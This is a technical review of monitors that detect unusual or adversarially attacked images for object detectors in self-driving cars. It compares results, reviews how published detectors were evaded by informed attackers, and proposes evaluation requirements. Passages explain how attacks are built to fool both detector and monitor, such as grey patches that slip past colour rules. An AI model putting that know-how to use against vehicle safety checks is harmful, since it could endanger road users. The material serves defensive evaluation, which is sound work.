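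For the new method in the last row, Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes and trained the detector to report them as an extra class. Its accuracy on known objects is only slightly lower than that of VOS, with an mAP of 40.6 compared with 42.0. However, it produced almost as many false boxes as correct ones in the first set (471 and 474). The method also changes the detector, so it can't be added as a monitor to a finished system.

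Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE only on unfamiliar objects, so their results are evidence about natural shift, although Lorenz and colleagues list SAFE among adversarially robust methods.

### Results by type of input

The rows below come from different networks and data sets, so a higher number doesn't always mean a better monitor. Only Hashemi et al., von Baußnern et al. and Ferreira et al. ran the same monitor on both natural shift and attacks, and of these only Hashemi et al. used an object detector. All the attacks in the table are digital, so none uses a printed patch.

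| Input | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Another driving data set | Hashemi and colleagues: 200 of 200 images detected | The cameras differ |
| Dense fog | von Baußnern and colleagues: AUROC 1.000; Keser and colleagues: 0.49 to 1.00, depending on the monitor | Artificial fog |
| Real rain and snow | Keser and colleagues: 65% and 96% detected | Best of many combinations; needs a second large network |
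| Unfamiliar objects, scored by image | Keser and colleagues: 84% of images with real obstacles detected | An alarm doesn't locate the object |
| Unfamiliar objects, scored by box | Ilyas and colleagues: VOS found 2.9% to 39.8% | The detector must first draw a box |
| Random noise | Hashemi and colleagues: 7, 91 and 100 of 100 detected as strength rose | The mild noise also made the detector miss objects |
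| One-step FGSM | Hashemi and colleagues: 65, 92 and 100 of 100; von Baußnern and colleagues: AUROC 0.848; Lorenz and colleagues: 0.53 to 0.74 on ImageNet | A weak attack that predicts little about others |
| Iterated attacks, small changes | von Baußnern and colleagues: AUROC 0.517 and 0.574; Lorenz and colleagues: 0.00 to 1.00 on ImageNet | Segmentation and classification networks |
| Iterated attacks, large changes | Gasimov: AUROC 0.75 to 0.99 for the two feature-space baselines | Visible noise on cropped signs; no natural shift tested |
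| Attack confined to one region | Lorenz and colleagues: AUROC 0.04 to 0.90 on ImageNet | A digital square on a classifier's image, much larger than a patch in a street frame |

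## Testing against an attacker who knows about the monitor

The attacks compared so far were ready-made and not designed to evade the monitors, yet several did. An attacker who targets the monitor should do better, and how much better affects whether one monitor can be used against both natural shift and attacks. Using one monitor for both assumes that attacked images are rare under the training distribution, that this rarity shows in the detector's features, that the monitor's score measures it, and that the attacker can't avoid it.

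### Whether attacked images are out of distribution

The best support for the first claim comes from monitors that use only the pixels. Gasimov's pixel flow was trained only on clean traffic signs, yet it separated attacked German signs almost perfectly. Von Baußnern and colleagues also cite work by Grosse and others, in which standard statistical models needed as few as 50 samples to detect the difference between clean and attacked images. But a difference between two groups of images can be too small to detect in a single frame, and a vehicle's monitor has to classify each frame as it arrives.

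These differences may also be specific to particular attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten monitors that relied on supposed differences between attacked and ordinary images. They got past all ten and concluded that no known property separates the two kinds of image. So images attacked with FGSM or PGD may be rare, while other images in the allowed set S fool the network and look ordinary.

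Under some definitions, an attacked image of an ordinary street is still in distribution. Lorenz and colleagues start from one such definition, used for a monitor called ALOE, by which a change that preserves an image's meaning doesn't affect whether the image is in distribution. An alarm on an ordinary street image with a faint perturbation would then be a mistake. Lorenz and colleagues add the condition that an attack changes which parts of the image the network relies on. They measured this with Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions that most affect a classifier's answer. The DeepFool attack succeeded on every image but left the heat maps of many images very similar to the originals. Fog can also change a heat map, so the added condition doesn't separate attacks from weather.

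A builder can leave the definition unsettled as long as they know whether every successful attack in the threat model leaves a trace that ordinary driving rarely produces, and whether the monitor checks where that trace appears.

### Features that match the wrong object

Von Baußnern and colleagues offer some support for the second claim. They multiplied pairs of activations in their segmentation network and compared the products for a clean image and altered versions of it. Each alteration switched some pairs on and others off in a different pattern. They suspect that attacks use neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, which would make the attacks easier to detect. But the comparison used only one image, and their finished monitor hardly responded to iterated attacks.

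Gasimov gives a reason to expect the opposite. If an attack makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the values in its later layers resemble those for a real speed limit sign, because the final output depends on them. A monitor trained on the features of real speed limit signs therefore doesn't flag the sign as unusual. Gasimov calls this the "Semantic Alignment Paradox" and uses it to explain why detection got worse with features from deeper layers.

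The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from a second cause that Gasimov names. Deeper layers also have more channels, up to 1,280 compared with about 64 in early layers, and a normalising flow is harder to train on so many values. The resemblance can't have been complete, since Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours still detected many of the same attacked signs. A builder could test the explanation directly by measuring whether an attacked object's features lie as close to those of the reported class as a real member's do.

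For an object detector, the features to compare depend on the attacker's goal. After a creation or alteration attack, the detector's features may resemble those of the falsely reported object, and after a hiding attack, they may resemble those of empty road. Fog can also make a pedestrian's features look like background, but unlike an attack, it isn't optimized to do so.

### Small patches and missing boxes

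The third claim is that unusual features help detect an attack only if the monitor's score responds to them. Mahalanobis distance responded to PGD attacks where most other scores failed. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to its use of the covariance between features.

Image-wide scores can also miss patches, because a patch that affects 2% of neurons can raise the interval monitor's score by at most 0.02. Suppose ordinary scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.015, and the threshold is 0.08, which gives a false alarm rate of 2.3%. A patched frame can then trigger an alarm only if it would have scored at least 0.06 without the patch, as 25% of frames would. If the threshold is set for one false alarm in 720,000 frames, at most about 0.04% of patched frames can trigger an alarm.

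Von Baußnern and colleagues argue that local changes spread through the network. They cite Nakka and Salzmann, who showed that an attack on one region of an image could change a segmentation network's labels for objects outside it. Lee and Kolter's printed patch suppressed detections of objects it didn't touch, which suggests that something similar happens in object detectors.

The spread-out effect also has to be strong enough to change the score noticeably. If a patch moved every neuron in the frame by 0.3 standard deviations, the share of neurons more than two standard deviations from their means would rise only from 4.6% to 5.5%. A score that adds up squared deviations would be more sensitive. Over 1,784 independent values, the size of von Baußnern and colleagues' larger sample, the same shift would raise the total by about 161, or 2.7 times its ordinary standard deviation. That real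 patches have such a wide effect is still a hypothesis, and Nakka and Salzmann themselves scored each pixel separately to detect their attacks.

A box-level monitor avoids dilution but has no box to score for an object that an attack has hidden. This can also distort test results. Suppose a tester attacks 100 pedestrians, the attack hides 80 of them, and the monitor flags 18 of the 20 remaining boxes. The detection rate is 90% over the remaining boxes but zero over the successful attacks, because all 18 alarms concern pedestrians the detector still found.

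The builder can narrow the gap by scoring candidate boxes before the software discards them. If an attack lowers the confidence of a pedestrian's best candidate from 0.72 to 0.45, the pedestrian disappears from the output, but the monitor can still check the candidate's features. Scoring all the candidates, like scoring every grid cell, adds thousands of chances for a false alarm. If the attack lowers the confidence to 0.01, the pedestrian's candidates may be impossible to tell from the rest of the road.

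Resemblance, dilution and missing boxes all help an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor. An informed attacker can also use them to decide where to look for ways to evade it.

### Two conditions at once

The fourth claim concerns what an attacker can avoid. An informed attacker needs a change δ from the allowed set S that satisfies two conditions on the same image:

$$f(x+\delta) \text{ contains the intended error}, \qquad s(x+\delta) < \tau,$$

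where s is the monitor score and τ the threshold. Natural shift never has to satisfy the second condition. Fog gets whatever score it gets, and nothing adjusts the droplets to bring the score down.

The detection rate for fog is therefore an average over foggy images, whereas the rate for an informed attacker is the share of images on which every successful change in S would raise an alarm. A single successful change that raises no alarm is enough to exclude an image from that share. Suppose 99.9% of the successful changes to an image would raise an alarm. A test that drew one of them at random would make the monitor look nearly perfect, but an attacker who could check 5,000 of them, drawn independently, would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that raises no alarm.

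The second condition still constrains the attacker, because a change that fools the network may be too large to escape detection. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis from Leiden University (Rojas, 2025), tested for this conflict on four image datasets. The proposed monitor compares the features of a trained network with those of smaller networks trained to imitate it on clean images. The smaller networks imitate it less closely on unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor uses the size of the disagreement as its score.

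Rojas made FGSM changes of increasing strength. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), the average score passed the threshold well before the classifier began to fail. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it passed the threshold only when the changes reached between 8 and 16 levels out of 255, and the classifier's accuracy had already dropped by then. On these two datasets, some changes are therefore strong enough to fool the classifier but too weak to raise an alarm.

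With the monitors set to a 10% false alarm rate, an attacker who knew about them failed to get past any of them on MNIST. On SVHN, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against the new monitor and almost always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had a very high success rate against every monitor. The abstract describes the new monitor as the only one to remain robust on two of the four datasets, but the others were also robust on MNIST.

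Mahalanobis distance had been the strongest monitor on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against attackers who ignored it, but it failed against attackers who knew about it. According to Rojas, such monitors need a large shift in feature space, and an attack can change the classifier's output while keeping the features close to natural ones. The new monitor also reacts to changes in the image itself, though this wasn't enough on the harder sets.

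The monitor's failures are stronger evidence than its successes, because Rojas limited the search to 20 steps without restarts to save computing time. A longer search might have broken the monitor on SVHN too. Street scenes are also much closer in variety to ImageNet than to SVHN's digits.

### What happened to published defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten monitors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not try to evade the monitor. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the monitor, five gave no additional protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

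A monitor with a high detection rate can still fail against an attacker who knows about it. One monitor trained on attacked digits detected 98.5% of new attacks that did not take it into account. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade it, every attack succeeded, and the average distance between the original and attacked images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Monitors that used another neural network to recognise attacks were the least effective. SAFE may have the same weakness, because its small network also learns from attacked images.

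The monitor that worked best on the simple images in MNIST was completely ineffective on the more complex ones in CIFAR-10. It estimated how crowded the feature space is around an image, much as nearest-neighbour methods do.

Another of the ten monitors, which used a randomised network, held up best. It still caught 60% of attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They worked out why the attempt had failed, designed a better attack, and fooled the monitor 98% of the time. Even a test designed with knowledge of the monitor can therefore mislead, because a builder who stopped after the first attempt could have published the 60% as evidence of robustness.

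Many builders of defences seem to stop testing too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine learning conferences, although each had come with some kind of adaptive test. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a standard software package, or on a paper's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks.

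Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, often tested on very small images, so it doesn't give a failure rate for monitors on vehicles. It still weakens the usual grounds for confidence in them, because defences based on many different principles did well against ready-made attacks but failed against attackers who knew about them.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

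Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to give the right answer in spite of it. People often assume that detection is easier.

The theorem concerns a classifier that may refuse to answer, which corresponds to a classifier and a monitor taken together. Such a system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every changed image within ε of x, either refuses or gives the right label. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

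1. Take an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. If the system gives it a label, use that label. It must be right, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. If the system refuses, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts. At least one exists, since x itself is close enough and the system accepts it.
3. Use the label of x′. The distance from x to x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so this label must also be right.

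The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The search in the second step is far too slow for practical use. But Tramèr points out that it needs no additional training data, and evidence suggests that a lack of data holds back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim to detect attacks at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2.

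This gives evaluators a quick check. If F is the false alarm rate, M the share of attacks missed and R the classifier's ordinary error rate, the claimed robust accuracy is at least

$$1-(F+M+R).$$

Suppose a monitor for CIFAR-10 has a 5% false alarm rate, misses 5% of attacks of up to 8 levels, and protects a classifier with a 4% error rate. These rates imply at least 86% accuracy under attacks of up to 4 levels. The best classifier Tramèr could cite, trained without outside data, reached about 79%. The monitor's two ordinary-looking error rates would therefore imply a record on a much-studied problem.

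Tramèr applied the check to 14 published defences, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One was the Mahalanobis monitor of Lee and others, which implied a classifier with 81% accuracy when the best known classifier reached 59%. These monitors are much more likely to have been weaker than reported than to contain major breakthroughs that nobody had noticed, since most had been tested only against fixed attacks. The check can't be applied to papers that give only an AUROC, because it needs a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold.

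Certified results closely match the theorem. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 levels, and a certified system that could refuse to classify reached 37% for changes of up to 8. The option to refuse therefore seems to about double the size of the attack a system can withstand at similar accuracy, which is useful but far from a solution.

The theorem doesn't cover patches. It requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour, and patch size doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose one 100-pixel patch changes the left edge of an image and another changes the right edge. A single patch that made both changes would have to span the whole width, covering far more than 200 pixels. Tramèr also considers only classifiers. The three steps don't seem to depend on the output being a single label, so they might carry over to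 boxes if a tester defined which outputs count as correct for each clean frame, but he didn't prove this. Because a hard problem may still be solvable, the result is a reason for suspicion but doesn't settle whether any particular monitor works.

### Keeping the monitor secret

Von Baußnern and colleagues recommend keeping their sampling points secret so that real attackers won't know the monitor. They didn't test this secrecy against an attacker who knew the method but not the points.

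Carlini and Wagner tested a similar attacker, who knew what kind of monitor was in place and how its builders had trained it, but had neither its parameters nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can build a similar monitor and find attacks that evade it, hoping they also evade the real one. Keeping the parameters and training data secret did little to protect the randomised monitor. Attacks made this way worked 90% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time when the changes were 15% larger.

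A vehicle maker also has to keep the sampling points secret in every car it sells. If all the cars share the same points, anyone who extracts them from one car has them for all. The maker could give each car different points, but would then have to train and calibrate a separate flow for each. Secrecy also doesn't help against attacks that already go unnoticed, such as the fixed pattern that von Baußnern and colleagues' monitor could barely detect. Keeping the details private is reasonable, but an evaluator shouldn't count it as protection.

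### Physical limits on the attacker

Attackers on a road usually have to print their patterns, which requires larger and smoother changes than a digital attack. Printing could therefore push an attack out of the range where, in Rojas's results, it fools the network without the monitor detecting it.

The pattern has to fool the detector and escape the monitor for as long as the attack lasts. If it escapes the monitor in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it gets through ten frames without an alarm only 35% of the time. Consecutive frames from a real camera resemble each other, so the true figure would lie between 35% and 90%. Requiring several abnormal frames before raising an alarm would reduce the monitor's advantage.

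But physical attackers also have advantages, such as being able to use strong colours and try the patch beforehand on a similar system. The experiments by Rojas and by Carlini and Wagner used digital changes to classifiers' images, so they can't show whether these advantages outweigh the physical limits. Gasimov also lists physical patches and informed attackers as limitations of the traffic-sign study. The argument from physical limits justifies testing with printed patterns but can't replace those tests.

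### Training for the worst case

A builder can also train a monitor on inputs that have been made as difficult as possible for it. In general form, the training looks for monitor weights φ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ordinary}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(s_\varphi(x+\delta),0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{abnormal}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(s_\varphi(x+\delta),1\big)\Big],$$

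where ℓ penalises a score on the wrong side, 0 stands for "ordinary" and 1 for "abnormal". The monitor thus has to recognise a kangaroo even when somebody has altered the image to make it look familiar.

Lorenz and colleagues list ALOE, OSAD and ATOM as monitors that use adversarial training. A fourth monitor, ADT, uses a separate network to tell ordinary inputs from abnormal ones, and they report that it clearly outperforms earlier methods under strong attacks. They add that these methods take a lot of computation and have been shown to work only on small images. Their table includes traffic signs among ALOE's test data, but a cropped image of a sign is much simpler than a street scene.

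Readers may also misunderstand "robust" here, because the formula's first term includes ordinary streets under attack and treats no alarm as the correct response. A monitor trained this way would be harder to trick into accepting a kangaroo as normal or giving false alarms, but it would learn not to raise an alarm when an attack hides a pedestrian. To catch that attack, the builder would have to label attacked streets as abnormal in training.

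Lorenz and colleagues take from ALOE the definition that a small change does not affect whether an image counts as out of distribution, but they also write that ALOE and the other robust monitors usually treat FGSM or PGD images as out of distribution. Before adopting one of these methods, a builder should find out how the attacked ordinary images were labeled in training. Either way, the training prepares the monitor only for the changes in S, so a monitor trained on faint perturbations may do no better against a sticker than one without that training.

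### Whether every monitor needs to pass

Lorenz and colleagues don't believe resisting adaptive attacks is the ultimate goal for OOD methods. They propose four levels of testing: strong ready-made attacks with standard settings, larger and more realistic images and networks, a deliberate countermeasure, and adaptive attacks. They want every new monitor tested on at least the first level, and they include the last for completeness.

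This is a sensible position for research on natural shift. Fog and unfamiliar objects are far more common than attackers, and a monitor that reliably detects them is valuable even if an expert could get past it. Resisting expert attackers is one of the hardest problems in machine learning, and requiring it of every such monitor would delay useful work.

A vehicle maker that claims its monitor catches attacks also needs to test it against adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool both the detector and the monitor. Passing the first level of testing shows only that the monitor catches attacks designed without regard to it. An adaptive attack does not require an expert at the roadside, because once somebody has designed a pattern that works, anyone with a printer can use it. A maker can avoid the adaptive test by claiming only that its monitor detects natural shift, but it then has to deal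 with attacks by other means.

### The minimum an evaluator should demand

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a checklist of common mistakes. Before accepting that a vehicle's monitor catches attacks, an evaluator should require at least the following.

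1. The builder fixes the layers, the threshold and any rule for combining frames before the test. If any of them changes, somebody has to design a new adaptive attack, because the old one was aimed at a different monitor.

2. The attackers know everything about the monitor and design an attack for it in particular. People who gain nothing from a good result should do this work. They should use strong iterated attacks, since Carlini and Wagner found that most monitors that catch FGSM fail against stronger ones.

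3. The main result is the joint success rate, the share of objects for which the detector makes the intended error and the monitor stays silent. The test should count only objects that the detector handles correctly without the attack. If it finds 1,000 pedestrians in clean frames, the attack hides 700, and the monitor misses 630 of those, the joint success rate is 63%. Hidden objects stay in the count even if a box-level monitor has nothing to score.

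4. The test uses the threshold that the vehicle will use. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, but a vehicle needs a much stricter limit.

5. The report counts the best attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each get past the monitor on half the images. If they succeed on different halves, the monitor protects none of the images, although its detection rate against each attack is 50%.

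6. The builder shows that the search for attacks worked. An informed attacker can always fall back on a ready-made attack, so the informed success rate should never be lower than the ready-made one. It also shouldn't fall when the attacker may make larger changes, because the smaller changes are still available. If either happens, the search has failed and the result says little about the monitor.

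7. The attacks cover hiding, creation and alteration, and include printed patterns filmed over a whole approach. For faint changes to every pixel, the evaluator should also compare the claim with the best robust classifiers, as Tramèr did.

8. The evaluator can run the code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten monitors because the designers hadn't released theirs.

If an informed attack fails on each of 300 independently chosen objects, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. More trials of the same attack can't rule out a better one, so the evaluator should also report what the attackers tried, how long they worked and why they stopped.

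## Adding checks that do not rely on unusual features

An attacker who keeps the detector's features ordinary can get past a monitor that checks only for unusual ones. A builder can add checks that use other evidence, such as the texture of a patch or a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames, or can change the detector so that attacks do less damage. Each defence depends on its own assumption about attacks, and few respond to unusual conditions that are not attacks, such as fog or a kangaroo on the road.

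### Finding a patch by its colours and edges

The most direct approach is to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, treat a patch as a group of out-of-distribution pixels in an otherwise ordinary image. Their ideal is a function g that makes every image ordinary while changing it as little as possible:

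$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'),x')\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad c(g(x'))=0,$$

where x′ is an image that somebody may have attacked, d measures the size of the change, and c is zero only for in-distribution images. Nobody can write down c for every possible street, so they replaced it with three rules about what patches tend to look like.

The frequency rule detects busy texture by moving a window of 8 by 8 pixels across the image and measuring how much fine detail each window contains. It discards windows where a depth map shows an edge, since the outline of a real object would explain the detail there. If the remaining windows include a roughly rectangular area of at least 3,000 pixels with enough fine detail, the rule blacks it out. The saturation rule blacks out any pixel whose surroundings contain many strongly saturated hues. The rare-colour rule sorts colours into 4,096 groups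 and replaces colours from groups that hardly ever occur in the training images with the nearest common colour.

They tested the rules on 165 images from the CARLA simulator, using Faster R-CNN and patches based on Lee and Kolter's method.

| Images | mAP | False boxes per image | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 44.67% | 0.81 | 43.72% |
| Attacked, no defence | 19.33% | 7.2 | 44.89% |
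| Clean, with the rules | 44.67% | 0.79 | 44.33% |
| Ready-made attack, with the rules | 44.33% | 0.89 | 43.20% |
| Adaptive attack in grey, with the rules | 38.00% | 3.3 | 43.85% |
| Adaptive attack in permitted colours, with the rules | 43.33% | 1.3 | 43.80% |

The attack more than halved mAP, almost entirely by adding false boxes. The share of objects missed rose by only about one percentage point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rules can suppress phantom objects, but it barely tests whether they can recover a pedestrian that an attack has hidden.

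The more damaging adaptive attack used a grey patch, which the colour rules don't flag, with a white cross through the middle to break up the area of fine detail. The other adaptive attack had more freedom in its colours but did less damage, which suggests that its search worked badly. Feng, Jha and Prakash accept that better attacks may exist, so the mAP of 38.00% is best read as an upper limit on how well the rules resist an informed attacker.

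The rules are also less reliable for small patches and unfamiliar scenery. An area of 3,000 pixels is a square about 55 pixels wide, so the frequency rule can't flag a patch on a distant sign. The rare-colour rule changed an average of 286 ordinary pixels per training image but 4,798 per test image, more than it changed in the patches. This didn't lower mAP, but both sets of images came from the same simulator, and a real camera in a new city might produce many more "rare" colours.

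### Training a network to find patches

A builder can also train a network to mark the patch instead of writing rules. *Segment and Complete* (2022) describes a network that makes a rough mask and a second step that completes the mask using the patch's expected shape. On COCO, with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, this gave an mAP of 45.0%, 30.6 points higher than without the defence, compared with 49.0% on clean images.

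The completion step guarantees that the completed mask covers the whole patch, provided the rough mask differs from the true one by no more than a set number of pixels. For example, if the patch is a square of known size, the software can black out every square of that size that differs from the rough mask by at most 1,000 pixels. The true square is among them if the rough mask is off by no more than 1,000 pixels.

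The guarantee depends entirely on the rough mask. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared *Segment and Complete* and several other methods with its own defence. Each of four stop-sign attacks succeeded exactly as often with *Segment and Complete* as with no defence, at rates between 37.5% and 85.1%, so it probably removed nothing. Against square patches on people, it cut the success rate from 58.7% to 12.4%. Wu, Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's design, which suits square patches with busy textures. The method also made detection take 5.6 times as long.

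Removing the wrong pixels can make a patch more likely to succeed. A smooth version of one stop-sign patch succeeded in 37.5% of images with no defence. That rose to 41.4% when software filtered out sharp changes in brightness, and to 48.3% when another program masked regions with high entropy, where pixels are hard to predict. Neither result is surprising, because a stop sign also has sharp edges and lettering, which these defences can remove.

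*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks, challenges the idea behind the frequency rule. It found that naturalistic patches, which look like ordinary pictures, are hard to defend against because of their data distribution rather than high frequencies, the commonly assumed cause. Training on its more varied collection of patches improved existing defences. Builders should therefore test patch removal on patches that look like adverts and photographs. They should also measure whether the detector finds the attacked object again, since a mask that correctly covers the patch may cover the object too.

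Some patch defences need much less computation. *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) reports a method that adds only 8% to the running time and reduces clean performance by 0.4%. Its tests covered hiding and creation attacks on six detectors. *DisPatch* (2025) repairs the image with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures, and describes patches as out-of-distribution data because the detector can't handle them. By that definition every successful patch is out of distribution, but its features may still be within the range that a monitor classifies as normal.

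### Finding regions that respond too strongly

Rossolini and others proposed locating the patch by finding regions of the network where neighbouring neurons respond unusually strongly, then masking the matching part of the image. This can detect a pattern that the interval monitor misses. Suppose a patch raises 25 neighbouring neurons to 1.5 standard deviations above their means. The interval monitor counts none of them, because each is within two standard deviations. But if the neurons vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2, which puts it 7.5 standard deviations above its mean. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, this falls to 2.1, so the advantage depends heavily on how correlated neighbouring neurons are.

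Over-activation analysis still relies on unusual features, but it can locate a small patch that an average over the whole frame would dilute. It should work best on patches that overwhelm the detector with strong signals. A trigger that moves the features closer to those of an empty street, like the one Lin and colleagues designed, produces fewer of these signals for it to detect.

### A guarantee against hidden objects

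*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) proves a guarantee about the object, rather than about the mask as in *Segment and Complete*. It adds a second network that estimates whether there is an object at each place in the image, and it limits how much a small patch can influence that estimate. The system raises an alarm if an object seems to be present where the detector has drawn no box.

The guarantee applies to each object that passes a certification test. If a hiding patch stays within the stated limits on size and position, the system either detects the object or raises an alarm. The proof covers every pattern the attacker could choose, so knowing how the system works doesn't help the attacker. The guarantee doesn't depend on the patch producing unusual features, and the system can still raise an alarm when the detector draws no box around a hidden pedestrian.

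Objects that fail the certification test have no such protection, and the proof doesn't cover creation attacks or larger patches. The system can also give false alarms on clean images when the second network finds an "object" that the detector correctly leaves out. An evaluator should therefore ask what share of pedestrians and signs at braking distance pass the test for a realistic patch size, and how often the alarm goes off on ordinary streets.

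Certified defences can also be slow. ObjectSeeker, for example, runs the detector many times with different parts of the image masked. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that it took 96.6 times as long as the detector alone. Their detector processed 66.9 frames a second on a small computer of the kind used in robots, so using ObjectSeeker would reduce that to about 0.7. ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of one stop-sign patch only from 72.8% to 65.1%, which they attribute to its difficulty with patches that overlap the object. *ARES* reduces computation by running in a fast, less secure mode by default, but any system that does this needs a reliable signal for when to switch modes.

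### Noticing a sudden disappearance

AdROD-II, one of the two versions of AdROD, compares detections between frames, a check that does not rely on unusual features. When a pedestrian walks away from the camera or behind a parked car, the bounding box around them usually shrinks before it disappears, but under a hiding attack it can disappear at full size.

The system follows each object with a Kalman filter, which predicts the position and size of the next box from the previous ones. If an object disappears without shrinking as expected, the system puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector doesn't find the object again within three frames, the system treats the loss as an attack and starts a heavier defence. On a drive towards a stop sign with a printed patch, the detector lost the sign at frame 126 and the heavier defence started at frame 128.

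The attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames with a wait of one frame, 5.8% with three, and 7.9% with five. But with the one-frame wait, almost every momentary miss started the heavier defence.

This check assumes that the detector finds the object at least once before the attack takes effect. If a patch works from the moment the sign comes into view, there is no track to interrupt. In rare simulated runs at 40 km/h, AdROD-II missed a stop because the sign appeared in too few frames to establish a track. The check also can't detect a false object that appears and stays. Because it reacts to any sustained disappearance, fog or strong glare might set it off. That would be useful for a general safety alarm but misleading if the vehicle reported it as an attack.

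Movement can also help detect wrong labels. *That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), which Sahu and colleagues cite, uses consistency over space and time to detect attacks that change an object's class. The idea is that an attacker may change the label a detector gives a car but can't easily change how the car moves. This check is less useful for signs, because a stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still.

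### Comparing cameras and recognising known attacks

The driving study by Sahu and colleagues, which tested blur, ghost objects and electromagnetic interference, also introduced AD², a network for detecting those attacks. It takes the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the three overlapping views, and another compares the two frames. The network labels the result as normal, blur, ghost objects or interference.

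AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, 1,780 of which were normal. It has 1.1 million parameters and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. However, the training and test images contained the same three attacks, simulated in the same way on different routes, so the result shows only that the network can recognise those attacks in new places.

AD² learns to tell four kinds of image apart, whereas an out-of-distribution monitor learns what is normal and treats everything else as suspicious. AD² has no label for a printed patch or a kangaroo, so it must give either one of its four labels, which could well be "normal". It could just as easily label fog as "blur".

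Sahu and colleagues also tried two OOD methods that learned only from clean images. Both separated blur perfectly, but had an AUROC of 0.50 for ghost objects and about 0.63 for interference. In the results table, they detected all the interference, but they also labelled nearly all the normal and ghost-object images as interference. Training on known attacks worked far better in this test than looking for anything unusual, but it was not tested on unknown attacks.

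The study recorded no false alarms in 1,780 samples, but if the samples are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 1,200 false alarms in ten hours at 20 frames a second. The study also didn't test an attacker who knew about AD². Sahu and colleagues expect such attacks to need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but that requirement wouldn't protect against the ghost-object attack, which changes the digital image directly.

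Comparing camera views also assumes that an attack will make them disagree. Sound waves or interference may affect each camera differently. But a patch on a van is a physical object, so every camera that can see it will record the same pattern from a slightly different angle.

### Checking size against depth

Depth measurements provide evidence that a printed pattern can't easily change. If a camera has a focal length of F pixels, an object H metres tall at a distance of Z metres appears

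$$h = \frac{FH}{Z}$$

pixels tall. With F at 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres appears 85 pixels tall. If the detector reports a pedestrian of that height but the depth sensor measures 5 metres, the "pedestrian" is only 43 centimetres tall and may be a picture on a van. A life-size poster would pass this check.

Feng, Jha and Prakash tried a rule of this kind. It raised mAP and reduced the number of false boxes, but also removed some correct detections. They blame this loss on noisy labels, which include many small boxes that don't match real objects.

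Depth can also reveal some objects that an attack hides from the detector, such as a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt, whose body a depth sensor can still measure. The vehicle can treat anything solid in its path as an obstacle, even if the detector misses it. This doesn't help with a hidden stop sign, because depth may show a plate on a pole but not what the sign means. Nor does it help with an alteration attack, which leaves the sign's shape and position unchanged. The check also depends on the depth sensor, which may perform badly in heavy rain or be attacked itself.

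### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training uses the worst-case training described for monitors on the detector itself. The detector runs as fast as before, but it resists only the attacks used in training and others like them. Wu, Guo and colleagues trained a detector on stop signs with patches, then attacked it with other patches and objects. The table compares how often the attacks succeeded against this detector and against AdROD-I, the version of their own defence that runs all the time. SysAdv is the patch that Wang, Luo and colleagues designed around braking distance.

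| Attack | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

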